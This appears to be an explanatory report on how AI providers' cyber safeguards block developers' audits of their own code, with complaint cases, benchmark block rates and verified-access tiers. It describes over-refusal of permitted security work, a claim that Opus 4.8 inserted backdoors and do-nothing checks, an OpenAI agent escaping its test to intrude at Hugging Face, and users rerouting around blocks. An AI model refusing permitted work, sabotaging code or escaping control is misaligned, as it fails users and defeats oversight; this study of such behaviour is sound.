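That summer, espeed, a developer auditing their own code, wrote on Hacker News that Fable 5 had found security flaws in it but then switched to Opus 4.8 on every prompt, even when asked to fix those flaws. They were especially annoyed because they believed Opus 4.8 had written the faulty code. Over several months, they had catalogued 27 cases in which, they said, Opus 4.8 had added backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or security checks that did nothing.

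espeed gives no examples and relied on Claude for the count, so it is hard to know how many of the 27 were real flaws. But the switch itself is expected under Anthropic's launch rule, and the case shows a weakness in using a fallback model for repairs. If the weaker model made the original mistake, it may not be the best one to correct it.

### August: warnings after the work was finished

In August, two Codex users described warnings that arrived after the model had done the work. The first, sergeykomlev, wrote in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* that they had built an export tool for an online service they ran. The tool let users and administrators move account records between internal systems. All the systems and data belonged to the service, and the work took place in an isolated development environment. Codex wrote the code without any objection, but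 about a day later OpenAI sent an automated warning for "Cyber Abuse".

OpenAI rejected sergeykomlev's appeal without identifying the prompt, rule or behaviour that had caused the warning. When sergeykomlev proposed including these details in future warnings, an OpenAI representative called the suggestion useful but could not promise a date. An export tool collects account data in bulk, as a thief might, and this might have triggered a monitor, but a developer can't confirm that without an explanation.

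The second user, horiyuko157, reported in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email* that they had been writing ordinary web pages and had recently built an editor for them. An OpenAI representative suggested that the editor project might have resembled a pattern of misuse, but said that only a manual review could confirm this and that details might not be available even then. Neither user mentions losing access to a model. The warnings are still relevant to self-audits because they suggest that developers can receive warnings for work that Codex completed without refusing.

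Later that month, *The safety penalty*, an essay from Cisco's threat research arm, Talos, drew wide attention to the problem for professional defenders. The essay describes a blocked investigation at Hugging Face in July, which was incident response, not an audit. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, names David Bianco as the essay's author and reports that Claude Opus and Fable refused a large part of the work.

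The intruder was an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI had turned off its usual safety classifiers for the test. Hugging Face began its investigation with models that had safety filters and finished it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. Bianco says that switching models delayed the response but doesn't say by how much.

Bianco accepts that such guardrails make sense for ordinary business users, but objects to outside companies controlling them during an emergency. He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to have another model ready. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting them is its business. Bianco warns that other organisations may wait months for the necessary hardware and lack the staff to run it, although they can rent open-weight models from hosting companies.

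### Herman Õunapuu's audit in November

In a techtipsy post of 19 November, Õunapuu describes auditing his own code after news that hackers had raised the temperature of freezers in an Estonian supermarket. He half-seriously asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements and accepted its one-line fix, but Anthropic's safeguards then stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM 5.3 and similar open-weight models hosted in the EU.

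Anthropic lets developers apply for verified access, but Õunapuu objected to the conditions. He would have had to wait several working days, show an ID card or passport, and give up any exemption from data retention. Losing the exemption worried him because the code was confidential. Anthropic might also have rejected his application. He thought it absurd to need approval to protect his own service when criminals can use open-weight models without any.

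He also wrote that he had had similar experiences before. He complained that when he asks whether an attacker could adapt a published exploit against his services, Claude refuses and points him to an older model that also tries to stop him. Anthropic probably means to restrict that kind of request, since adapting an exploit is close to writing one. The November audit is harder to explain because, since at least October, Anthropic's help page had allowed everyone to look for flaws in their own source code.

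One possible explanation is that the safeguards stopped Õunapuu from confirming the flaw. Claude Code had already found it, which Anthropic allows, and he says the first thing the open-weight models did was prove it. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block people who try to validate exploits, even though its policy permits some demonstrations. If so, Claude Code behaved much as the rules suggest it would, and those rules let a developer learn about a flaw without letting them check it.

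However, Õunapuu complains in the post's subtitle that Claude found the problem and then refused to fix it. If he meant this literally, the safeguards blocked the patch itself. Anthropic classes such patches as benign, so the block would have been a false positive by the company's standards, or a result of the safety margin. The classifier may also have reacted to the description of the flaw earlier in the conversation, though he wanted only a one-line change.

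If Õunapuu was still using the original Fable 5, the stricter early rules on searching source code may have applied.

It is also unclear what he meant by "stopped". If he had turned off automatic switching, he may have seen the pause that Anthropic describes for that setting. Otherwise, Opus 4.8 may have blocked the request as well. His remark that an older model still tries to stop him fits the second possibility better.

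The confirming step seems the most likely explanation because it fits the order of events and a known weak point in Anthropic's rules. But the subtitle counts against it, and there is no way to be sure without the prompt, the error message or the model's name. Õunapuu mentions no response from Anthropic.

Õunapuu ended by accusing Anthropic of making the world less safe. His own case does not support this, since he learned of the flaw through Claude and fixed it with another model's help. He did lose time and patience, as well as his goodwill toward Anthropic. A developer who knew less about open-weight models, or cared less, might have left the flaw unrepaired, but nobody in these reports describes doing so. Õunapuu also wondered whether Anthropic wanted to provoke regulation that would keep out competitors before its stock market launch, but he offered no evidence.

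### What the interruptions cost

Developers lost time, though nobody measured how much. Becker's colleagues had to restart sessions, the Cursor developer could not continue with either version of Opus, and Hugging Face had to set up another model during an emergency. A developer who restarts a self-audit also loses what the agent had worked out about the code. The agent would have to read the invoice pages again and rediscover which checks were missing. This follows from how the agents work, but none of the complaints describes it in detail.

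The February case on Hacker News also shows that developers can be unsure which model is answering. The customer noticed a change in speed and feel, but models also slow down for ordinary reasons, and only the log showed which model had answered. Two other episodes in 2026 added to the mistrust, though neither involved security audits. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June for the hidden limits on AI development in Fable 5, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code in ways that made it worse. A developer who remembers these episodes may suspect a hidden limit whenever the model does badly, even if it has just made a mistake.

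Customers also resented paying for a model they did not get. In the thread that usefulposter started, the user zb3 wrote that if OpenAI reroutes a paid request without the customer's consent, "this is called stealing". The log shows that at least one Pro subscriber received GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. It is unclear how much value the subscriber lost, because none of the people who complained ran the same task on both models and compared the results.

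Developers might also stop asking about security. After the unexplained warning, sergeykomlev no longer knew how to use Codex safely for normal work, and asked whether other developers had changed how they asked about logins, exports and administrative tools. This is the closest any of the reports comes to showing avoidance. Avoidance would be a sensible reaction to an unexplained warning, but people who quietly leave out the security review would have nothing to post about, so we can't tell from public complaints how common it is.

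Some users switch models when a request is blocked. Õunapuu and Hugging Face both did, and Cursor recommended it to its customers. Others reword their requests and try again. If either approach works, the developer gets the audit done, and the provider may never learn that its filter blocked something harmless. It is not known whether developers are leaving the restricted models in large numbers.

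Many of the developers who complained resented being treated as suspects. Õunapuu compared AI models to kitchen knives, which can also hurt people but which he can buy without an application and an ID. The forum user who complained about paying $2,400 a year was annoyed that long-standing customers had to identify themselves like strangers. This resentment could keep honest developers from seeking verified access, which would leave them under the tightest limits. Õunapuu's decision fits this, though he also had practical objections. Helton applied and was approved within days.

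### How far to trust the complaints

People who post about a tool are mostly those it has annoyed, and a developer whose audit ran smoothly has no reason to file a bug report, so the complaints don't show what share of audits failed. The number of people affected is also uncertain. The Register's count of more than 30 would represent a few hundred people if one affected user in ten complained, but tens of thousands if only one in a thousand did.

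Rerouting could affect a very small portion of traffic, as OpenAI said it would, and still affect a large share of security requests. Suppose that 2% of Codex requests involved security and OpenAI rerouted a quarter of them. Rerouting would affect only 0.5% of all traffic, but a developer doing an audit would lose the chosen model on one request in four.

Most of the reports also leave out the prompt. In the bug report about Opus 4.7 that Cursor answered, the steps for reproducing the problem were "use opus 4.7". Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or the provider meant to stop the request. Even the prompt may not be enough. Protos mentions Olivia Scharfman, a biologist who said that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 when she greeted it. A greeting contains nothing to flag, so the classifier was probably reacting to other material the model had, such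 as saved information about her work.

A few complaints may also come from people who left out something they did. This seems unlikely for those who wrote under their own names about their own products, but it is a real possibility for anonymous accounts, and providers have information about those accounts that the public doesn't.

Still, some of the evidence doesn't depend on angry customers' accounts. The February log line includes the weaker model's name, and Helton published the error in full. Cursor saw the same false positives among many customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both conceded that their filters catch legitimate work. So it is well established that these interruptions happen, including to people who are not doing security work. The evidence is much weaker for self-audits, because only Õunapuu and espeed clearly describe one firsthand, and neither shows the prompt.

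Favourable accounts rarely mention security audits. In the long review *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi called Opus 4.7 the most intelligent model in its class and planned to use it for coding, but noted strange refusals that Anthropic had only partly fixed. The Cursor developer worked with Opus 4.6 for weeks without trouble before the new model's filters interfered. The two self-audits are also partly favourable, since Claude Code found Õunapuu's flaw and Fable 5 found espeed's before the safeguards were triggered. Either developer might have had no complaint if they had wanted only a list of problems.

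## How often audits are interrupted and how much quality is lost

The complaints show that interruptions happen, but a developer choosing a model for an audit also needs to know how often. Providers that publish a figure usually give the share of all their traffic that they flag, which is a poor guide to how often security audits are interrupted. A count of interrupted audits would be more useful, but it would not show how many flaws the developer missed because of the interruptions.

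### What the providers report

OpenAI's forecast that rerouting would affect "a very small portion of traffic" contains no number and covers everything people did with Codex.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to early data. This figure again covers all sessions, and it includes switches to Opus 4.8 for biology, chemistry and distillation (attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model) as well as cybersecurity. It also predates the stricter cyber classifier of 30 June. Audits are probably a small share of sessions, so they could have almost any interruption rate and the overall figure could still be below 5%.

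In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that its newest cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the improvement more cautiously, as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Neither figure shows how common the problem was to begin with, since a 60% cut could be a drop from 50% to 20% or from 1% to 0.4%. Anthropic later reported a similar cut in blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. If the two figures measured the same thing, Fable 5.2 would wrongly flag about 16% as many requests as Fable 5 did, but the actual rate would still be unknown.

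Two tests in the Fable 5.1 system card are closer to what a developer needs because they use real security traffic. In the first, Anthropic used a language model to grade a sample of conversations in which people looked for software flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive flaw-finding than Fable 5, and about as much as Opus 5 at launch. The second covered purely defensive work such as secure coding and patching known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

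These samples probably make the filters look somewhat better than they are for self-audits. The defensive sessions came from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which had their own cyber filters, so people who gave up after repeated blocks would be under-represented. The grader may also have excluded audits where the developer asked for proof of a flaw, since these are not obviously "purely defensive".

The same system card suggests that the models themselves cause few of the interruptions. With the separate classifiers switched off, Fable 5.1 refused none of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects sent through the API, and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. The requests cover 16 policy areas, so this isn't a test of security work specifically, but it fits the earlier finding that provider filters caused nearly all refusals on a set of vulnerable programs.

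### From flagged requests to interrupted audits

An audit consists of many requests, and one flag is enough to interrupt it. If each request has a chance p of being flagged, and flags are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per request, an audit of 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one interruption.

A made-up example shows how one filter can produce both the small figures and the large ones. Suppose 2% of sessions are security audits, every session contains 100 requests, and the provider flags 1% of requests in audits and none elsewhere.

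| What someone counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all requests flagged | 0.02% |
| Share of all sessions interrupted | 1.3% |
| Share of audits interrupted | 63% |

The provider could truthfully say that it flags one request in 5,000, and developers could truthfully say that their audits usually get interrupted.

By the same formula, a better classifier may disappoint people who run long audits. If the chance of a flag per request falls by 60%, from 1% to 0.4%, the share of audits with an interruption falls by only about half, from 63% to 33%. With the same 60% drop from 5% to 2%, the share falls only from 99% to 87%, and most developers would hardly notice.

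Rates from different studies are hard to compare. For example, models from 2024 refused 12.2% of student defenders' prompts, but that is a rate per prompt, so it can't be compared with a rate for whole sessions.

In practice, however, flags cluster, because an agent resends the earlier conversation with every request. Code that mainly handles logins and permissions will probably also cause more flags than code that draws charts.

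This clustering makes interruptions rarer but worse. In the example, audits average one flag each. If flags came in groups of ten, with each group in a single audit, only 10% of audits would be interrupted, but the developers running them would find it very hard to finish on the chosen model. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular developer's risk.

### Blocks while agents attacked mobile applications

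The highest measured interruption rates come from *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test that goes further than a self-audit. Five AI agents had to find and exploit flaws in 13 open-source Android applications, such as the home-automation app Home Assistant. Each agent had two hours per run and submitted one exploit, which the researchers replayed against a fresh copy of the application. Hidden checks then tested whether the exploit broke a security rule, for example by letting one user read another's file.

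Anthropic's systems blocked Claude Code at least once in 24 of 96 runs with Opus 4.8 (25.0%) and 42 of 99 with Opus 5 (42.4%), counting only runs with a saved transcript. A block was the last event in 51 of the 66 blocked runs. The researchers used an account with verified access and expect the rates to be generally higher without it.

The researchers saw no refusals in 276 transcripts from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.2. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that OpenAI interferes less, because the OpenAI account also had verified access and these three models ran in a different program, OpenCode. For two of the models, the researchers had to search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with", which could miss refusals worded differently.

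The agent had to write a complete exploit, which is more than most developers want from an audit, and the applications belonged to other people. But half of the test closely resembles the invoicing example. In that half, the agent had an ordinary account on the application's server and tried to access things that belonged to other users. The instructions mentioned records that anyone can open by guessing a number because the server doesn't check who owns them. In the other half, the agent wrote a malicious app to run on the victim's phone.

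| Task and material given to the agent | Opus 4.8 runs with a block | Opus 5 runs with a block |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious app, compiled application only | 9 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| Malicious app, with source code | 12 of 26 | 10 of 26 |
| Ordinary server account, compiled application only | 1 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| Ordinary server account, with source code | 2 of 21 | 10 of 24 |

The last row is the closest to a self-audit. Opus 5 ran into a block in 42% of these runs and Opus 4.8 in about 10%. The number of runs is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Opus 4.8 can serve as a fallback, since it can often continue this kind of work when a stronger model can't.

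Opus 5 was blocked about as often with source code as with compiled files, even though Anthropic's rules on looking for flaws are looser for source code. This is probably because the agents also had to write exploits, which Anthropic restricts in both cases. Developers should see fewer blocks if they want only a list of suspected flaws, but may see just as many if they want an exploit to prove each one.

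### Switches on ordinary command-line work

Agents can also lose the chosen model on tasks that mostly have nothing to do with security. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. Typical tasks include compiling a program and repairing a Git repository, and a few involve security, such as recovering the password of an encrypted archive. The study mainly examined how agents cope with restrictions on the computer they work on, so each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 801 trials per model.

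Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 at least once in 27.6% of its trials. Anthropic had reported 20.9% for this benchmark. The researchers probably ran their trials after Fable 5 returned with the stricter classifier in July, which may explain part of the increase.

Both figures are at least four times the "less than 5%" that Anthropic reported for ordinary sessions. The figures are compatible because many ordinary sessions are short or involve no code, while every benchmark trial has an agent running commands. The benchmark also includes biology tasks, which Fable 5's broad biology filter would have caught. An audit resembles a benchmark trial much more than an average session, and it has more security content than most of the 89 tasks, so audits on the original Fable 5 were probably interrupted more than 27.6% of the time. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have looser rules and should interrupt audits less often.

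The switches were concentrated in a minority of trials. Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of all requests made to Fable 5, but Fable 5 handled 72.4% of trials alone. Opus 4.8 handled 12.9% alone, and the two shared the rest. If the switches had occurred at random at the same overall rate, Opus 4.8 would have answered at least one request in 97% of trials with only ten requests. The clustering is partly by design, since a conversation tends to stay with Opus 4.8 after a switch.

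Besides these switches, OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters interrupted 98 trials outright, across five models. These interruptions fell on only 16 of the 89 tasks, whereas random interruptions would have hit about 60. One task, called "vulnerable-secret", accounted for 18 of them and set off both companies' filters at every level of restriction. So the content of the task seems to matter most. Chance also plays a part, because OpenAI's filter sometimes stopped one attempt at a task and let an identical attempt through.

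Whether a flag ended a trial depended heavily on whether the software running the model tried again. Davidovich and colleagues had no verified access at OpenAI, whose filter flagged GPT-5.6 Sol in 43 of 801 trials (5.4%). Codex reconnected and retried, and 25 of those 43 trials ran to completion. Anthropic's filter flagged Opus 5 about as often, in 39 trials, but Claude Code did not retry and all 39 ended there.

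A fallback model doesn't always complete the work. On a protein-design task, Fable 5 passed every request to Opus 4.8, which then refused the same content.

### Newer models on office tasks

The models in these tests are no longer the newest. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, but on office work instead of code audits. The agent has to look up company records to decide whether the person asking has permission. In one task, a supervisor wants to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The agent should stop in the version of the task where the notice is already in force, and approve the payment in the version where it takes effect later.

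Opus 5.5 left 7.3% of the legitimate tasks unfinished, GPT-6.1 Sol 11.6% and GPT-6 Astra 15.8%. These figures combine provider blocks with the agents' own refusals and ordinary mistakes, so they are upper limits on how often a provider blocked legitimate tasks. They can't be applied to audits, where the material and requests look much more like an attack.

The results suggest that a model can be careful without leaving as many legitimate tasks unfinished as Astra did. Astra took a prohibited action in 0.9% of the runs where it should have stopped, and Google's Gemini 4 did so in 1.8%. But Gemini 4 left 5.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished, about a third of Astra's rate.

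### How much worse the result is

An interruption may delay an audit by a few seconds or end it. On the command-line tasks, outright blocks reduced success rates only slightly on average. When the computer had no added restrictions, the five affected models failed because of a provider's intervention in 18 of 1,335 trials (1.3%), and no model's success rate fell by more than 2.2 percentage points.

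That leaves out the less visible loss of quality when Fable 5 handed work to Opus 4.8. In the same trials, Fable 5 with its fallback completed 79.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 alone completed 74.9%. If Opus 4.8 did 29.9% of Fable 5's work, matching its share of requests, and the tasks it took over were no harder than the others, Fable 5 would have completed about 81% without the fallback. Switching would then have lowered the completion rate by roughly two percentage points overall and six points on the work that Opus 4.8 took over. This estimate is rough because, with so few trials, a gap of a few points between two models could partly be chance.

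Security work probably loses more quality than other work because it triggers the filters far more often. At launch, Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cyber tasks with the fallback turned off, and the model made no progress. With the fallback on, a developer whose whole audit is flagged gets roughly Opus 4.8's performance rather than Fable 5's.

The size of this difference probably depends on the step of the audit. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, with its safeguards off. In a test on open-source programs, it found a memory error that at least crashed the program in 78.7% of trials, slightly less often than Mythos 5 and Opus 5. But it wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on an old version of Firefox, compared with 131 for Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 follows the same pattern, developers who are switched to it lose less quality when looking for flaws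 than when proving that the flaws can be exploited.

However, memory errors are a poor guide to web applications, because a flaw such as a missing ownership check doesn't cause a crash. In the mobile tests, all 124 successful runs broke a rule specific to the application, such as who may read which file. The researchers ran general checks for crashes and leaked secrets for 80 of these runs, and the checks caught nothing.

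Those mobile tests also give a rough idea of how much blocks reduce success. The two Claude models produced a working exploit in 11 of the 66 runs with a block (17%) and in 38 of their other 134 runs (28%). If the blocked runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, blocks prevented about two in five of their successes. The true share is higher if the filter intervenes mainly when an agent is close to a working exploit, because those runs would otherwise have done better than average. But the filter may instead intervene when an agent is stuck on a hard application and trying one attack after another, and many of those runs would have failed anyway.

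Zhang, Huang and colleagues do not estimate what Claude would have found without the blocks. Across all runs, Opus 4.8 found 9 distinct flaws and Opus 5 found 10, while GPT-5.5 found 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol found 14. The blocks may explain some of that gap, but so may differences between the models or the programs they ran in.

The test also counts only working exploits. A run that was blocked after Claude described a flaw would score zero, even though the description would be useful to a developer. These figures could therefore overstate the loss to someone who mainly wants to find and fix flaws.

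### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares how many flaws the same model finds and fixes in the same code with and without safeguards. Fable and Mythos would suit this comparison well, because they are the same model with different safeguards.

Researchers could start with a set of web applications that contain known flaws, ranging from a missing ownership check to something as complicated as the mixed-up invoices. They should plant the flaws themselves or use unpublished ones, since a model may remember public ones from its training. They would then run the same six-step audit in three ways:

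- with Fable on an ordinary account, using its default fallback
- with Mythos and no cyber safeguards
- with Opus 4.8 from start to finish

Comparing Fable with Mythos would show how much the safeguards reduce audit quality, and comparing Fable with Opus 4.8 would show how much of the stronger model's advantage paying customers still get.

The prompts should be written as a developer would write them, without mentioning attacks. For each flaw, the researchers would record separately whether the agent described it, proved it and fixed it without locking out legitimate users. They should also note whether the final summary mentioned any switch to another model. Testing patched copies of the same applications would show how often each arrangement raises false alarms.

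If Mythos found 80% of the flaws and Fable 70%, such a study would need about 290 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. It would need more in practice, because attempts on the same application tend to succeed or fail together. In the mobile tests, for example, agents that had only the compiled application succeeded on 28.8% of tasks, but with just 13 applications, the 95% interval ran from 14.4% to 46.2%. Adding applications would help more than repeating the audit on the same ones.

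Automated runs can't show what people do after an interruption. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. To measure the effect on developers' code, researchers would have to randomly assign real developers to a model with or without safeguards and check weeks later which flaws remained.

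Providers could estimate the effect of blocking more easily from their own records, by comparing requests that score just above a classifier's threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be very similar, so if developers whose requests were blocked committed fewer security patches afterwards, the block would be the most likely cause. Only providers have the data to make this comparison.

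## Proving identity to get fuller access

Because a developer and a thief can send identical requests, Anthropic and OpenAI run verified access programmes that loosen the limits for users whose identity and work they have checked. Passing an identity check under a false name is harder than falsely claiming permission in a prompt. A provider that has checked a user's passport also knows who is responsible for the account if it is later used in an attack.

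### How verification changes the odds

Verification helps if attackers are less likely than honest users to complete it. Suppose a million people ask for security help and 1,000 of them are attackers. If one honest user in ten gets verified but only one attacker in 50 does, the verified group contains 99,900 honest users and 20 attackers. The odds that a user is an attacker are 1:999 in the full group and about 1:5,000 in the verified group. A provider that blocks requests when the odds exceed 1:1,000 would block everyone if it had no verification, but with verification it could let the verified group through.

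The numbers are invented, and the fivefold improvement comes entirely from the assumption that attackers are five times less likely to get through. Attackers who get through may also be more capable than average. Among people who never apply, the share who are malicious rises slightly, to about one in 920, so the provider has a little more reason to keep limiting their access, although nearly all of them are honest.

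OpenAI says in its application form for organisations that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse and that it also relies on other safeguards.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026. In July the programme still had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models (Anthropic, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*). On 6 October Anthropic introduced three tiers and merged the programme with Project Glasswing, which had supplied Mythos to organisations that secure critical software (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

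| Level | Who can apply | Main work it unlocks | Models with looser limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations on any paid plan | Triaging and validating flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations on Enterprise or the API, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | The same |
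| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations on Enterprise or the API, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and flight systems | The same |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Triaging flaws, code review, checking patches, malware analysis | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | These, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models and specialised Cyber models |

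A self-audit should need only Defense Access, which covers validating flaws. That ought to include the test request for another user's invoice, even though it is technically an exploit, because there is hardly any other way to validate a missing ownership check.

Anthropic tested each tier's limits by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multistage attacks five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without verified access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none and the model completed 34. These were complete attacks, which Defense Access is meant to block, so the results are little help in predicting how it treats audits. Anthropic warns that users in every tier may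 still hit blocks on permitted work, but doesn't say how often.

The programme does not cover Fable, which would presumably keep falling back to Opus 4.8 even for a verified developer. Mythos is therefore the better choice for verified developers who want the strongest model. On the Pro plan, Mythos costs extra because it runs only on usage credits.

The October tiers may have reduced what some users can get. On 2 September, Anthropic told the firm Fintable in an approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that the safeguards would no longer block activities such as basic penetration testing by default. That work now requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. Existing members keep their old terms on the models they already used, but Anthropic moves them to one of the new tiers for newer models.

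Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about some of the rules. On its October help page, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. It now aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and says high demand is delaying Red Team responses. One researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), got approval under the old single-level system about three hours after applying. On the current page, Anthropic tells Red Team applicants to replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses to call a model) every seven days, but in its set-up instructions it tells them to turn API keys off. The current page offers Mythos to individuals through Defense Access, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to "vetted organizations".

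The October page listed finding flaws in one's own source code as work that needs no verification. The current page leaves it out of the list, which includes reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging alerts. Anthropic has announced no change, so the current list is probably a shorter summary of the same rule.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red levels

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI later listed three kinds of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attacks. By 11 August, the company had split the programme into two tiers, as Moon reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026).

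Daybreak Blue is the only level that individuals can apply for, and it does not loosen the limits on OpenAI's newest models. Someone with Blue must choose between GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals and GPT-6.2 Astra with the usual number of refusals. However, Blue users in an organisation that also has Red approval can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models. GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, needs separate approval even for users with Red approval.

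Approval takes effect only once someone turns Daybreak on. It is off by default in the Codex app, and a developer who forgets to turn it on gets the standard safeguards. In an organisation, an administrator must first enable access for the user or the project. A verified developer who still gets refusals should check these settings before assuming the classifier is the cause.

### What the providers ask for, and why

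Anthropic and OpenAI both use an outside firm, Persona, to check identities. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It rejects photocopies, mobile driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic can view them, for example when someone appeals. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These checks help OpenAI tell authorized work from anonymous or abusive use.

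An attacker could avoid the identity check by stealing a verified account, so both providers have strict rules for signing in. OpenAI requires individuals to have a hardware security key, a small device storing a sign-in credential that attackers can't easily copy or obtain through a fake login page. It moved the deadline for existing members from 1 September to 1 October. A pack of two keys made for OpenAI users costs $68, as Jadhav reports in *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries* (2026), but other certified keys also work.

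Anthropic requires Defense Access users to sign in with multi-factor authentication and to replace their software's API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, users will need a sign-in method that resists phishing, and long-lived API keys will no longer work. Anthropic says developers often accidentally publish such keys in public code repositories. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes the replacement, which issues short-lived credentials that soon become useless if leaked.

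Anthropic also requires users to let it retain their traffic so that it can detect misuse and have people review automated warnings. In April, when Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* was the application form, customers with zero data retention, an agreement that Anthropic won't store their traffic, could not join. Those that have this exemption for Fable or Mythos can now use it within the programme. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control, but that option was not yet generally available in early December. OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak.

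Both programmes are for internal work unless the provider approves other uses. A firm that wants to use Anthropic's verified access on customers' code must apply again for each service. In an approved service, the firm's staff run the model and the customer sees only finished results, such as a report or a patch. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that customers can prompt directly, and it may remove firms that serve customers without approval. OpenAI bars customers and other outsiders from Daybreak access and sends firms that want to build products to a separate partner programme.

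Unless restricted, a verified firm could pass its looser limits on to people nobody has checked. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will repurpose the model's abilities or pass them on.

### A solo developer, a maintainer and a ten-person firm

Suppose the developer of the invoicing application works alone and pays for Claude Pro. To apply for Defense Access, they sign in to Anthropic's verification portal, choose individual verification, show a passport, perhaps take a selfie, describe their security work and accept the terms. Access turns on automatically after approval.

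Developers who audit their own code may not qualify for fuller access. Anthropic says the tier is for open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, individual researchers and people who regularly do security work. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the individual researchers need a record of reporting flaws. A developer who audits one private application twice a year fits none of these descriptions well. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

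At OpenAI, the same developer needs a paid plan, a hardware key and at least one other secure way to sign in. OpenAI then disables password sign-in and the usual email recovery. A developer who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't restore it. OpenAI checks the developer's identity only after this set-up, so a rejected applicant will already have bought the key. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which doesn't favour the owner of a small invoicing product.

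As a rough guide, suppose applying for verification takes three hours, blocks waste an hour of each audit, and verification would prevent half of that loss. Applying then saves as much time as it took after six audits, which is three years at two audits a year but six weeks at one a week. For an ordinary web application, a developer can use the standard model for tasks that seem unrestricted, such as code review, and run the test request by hand. Verification makes sense even for a single audit if the flaw is hard to prove, as with a memory error.

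Open-source maintainers have a stronger case because Anthropic names them among those who may apply, and they can link to public evidence of their work. They also give up less by accepting data retention, because their code is already public. Individual approval covers only the person who applied, so each maintainer of a project needs their own. Maintainers who publish under a pseudonym must still show Persona their real identity.

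The two programmes have different rules for research into flaws in other people's libraries. Anthropic counts independent research as internal use if the researcher follows the bug bounty's rules or reports flaws privately to the maintainers. OpenAI allows tests only on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. A maintainer who traces a bug to a dependency might therefore need permission before using OpenAI's models to test it further.

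Maintainers can also get a security scan without verified access to a model. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects for free if they opt in.

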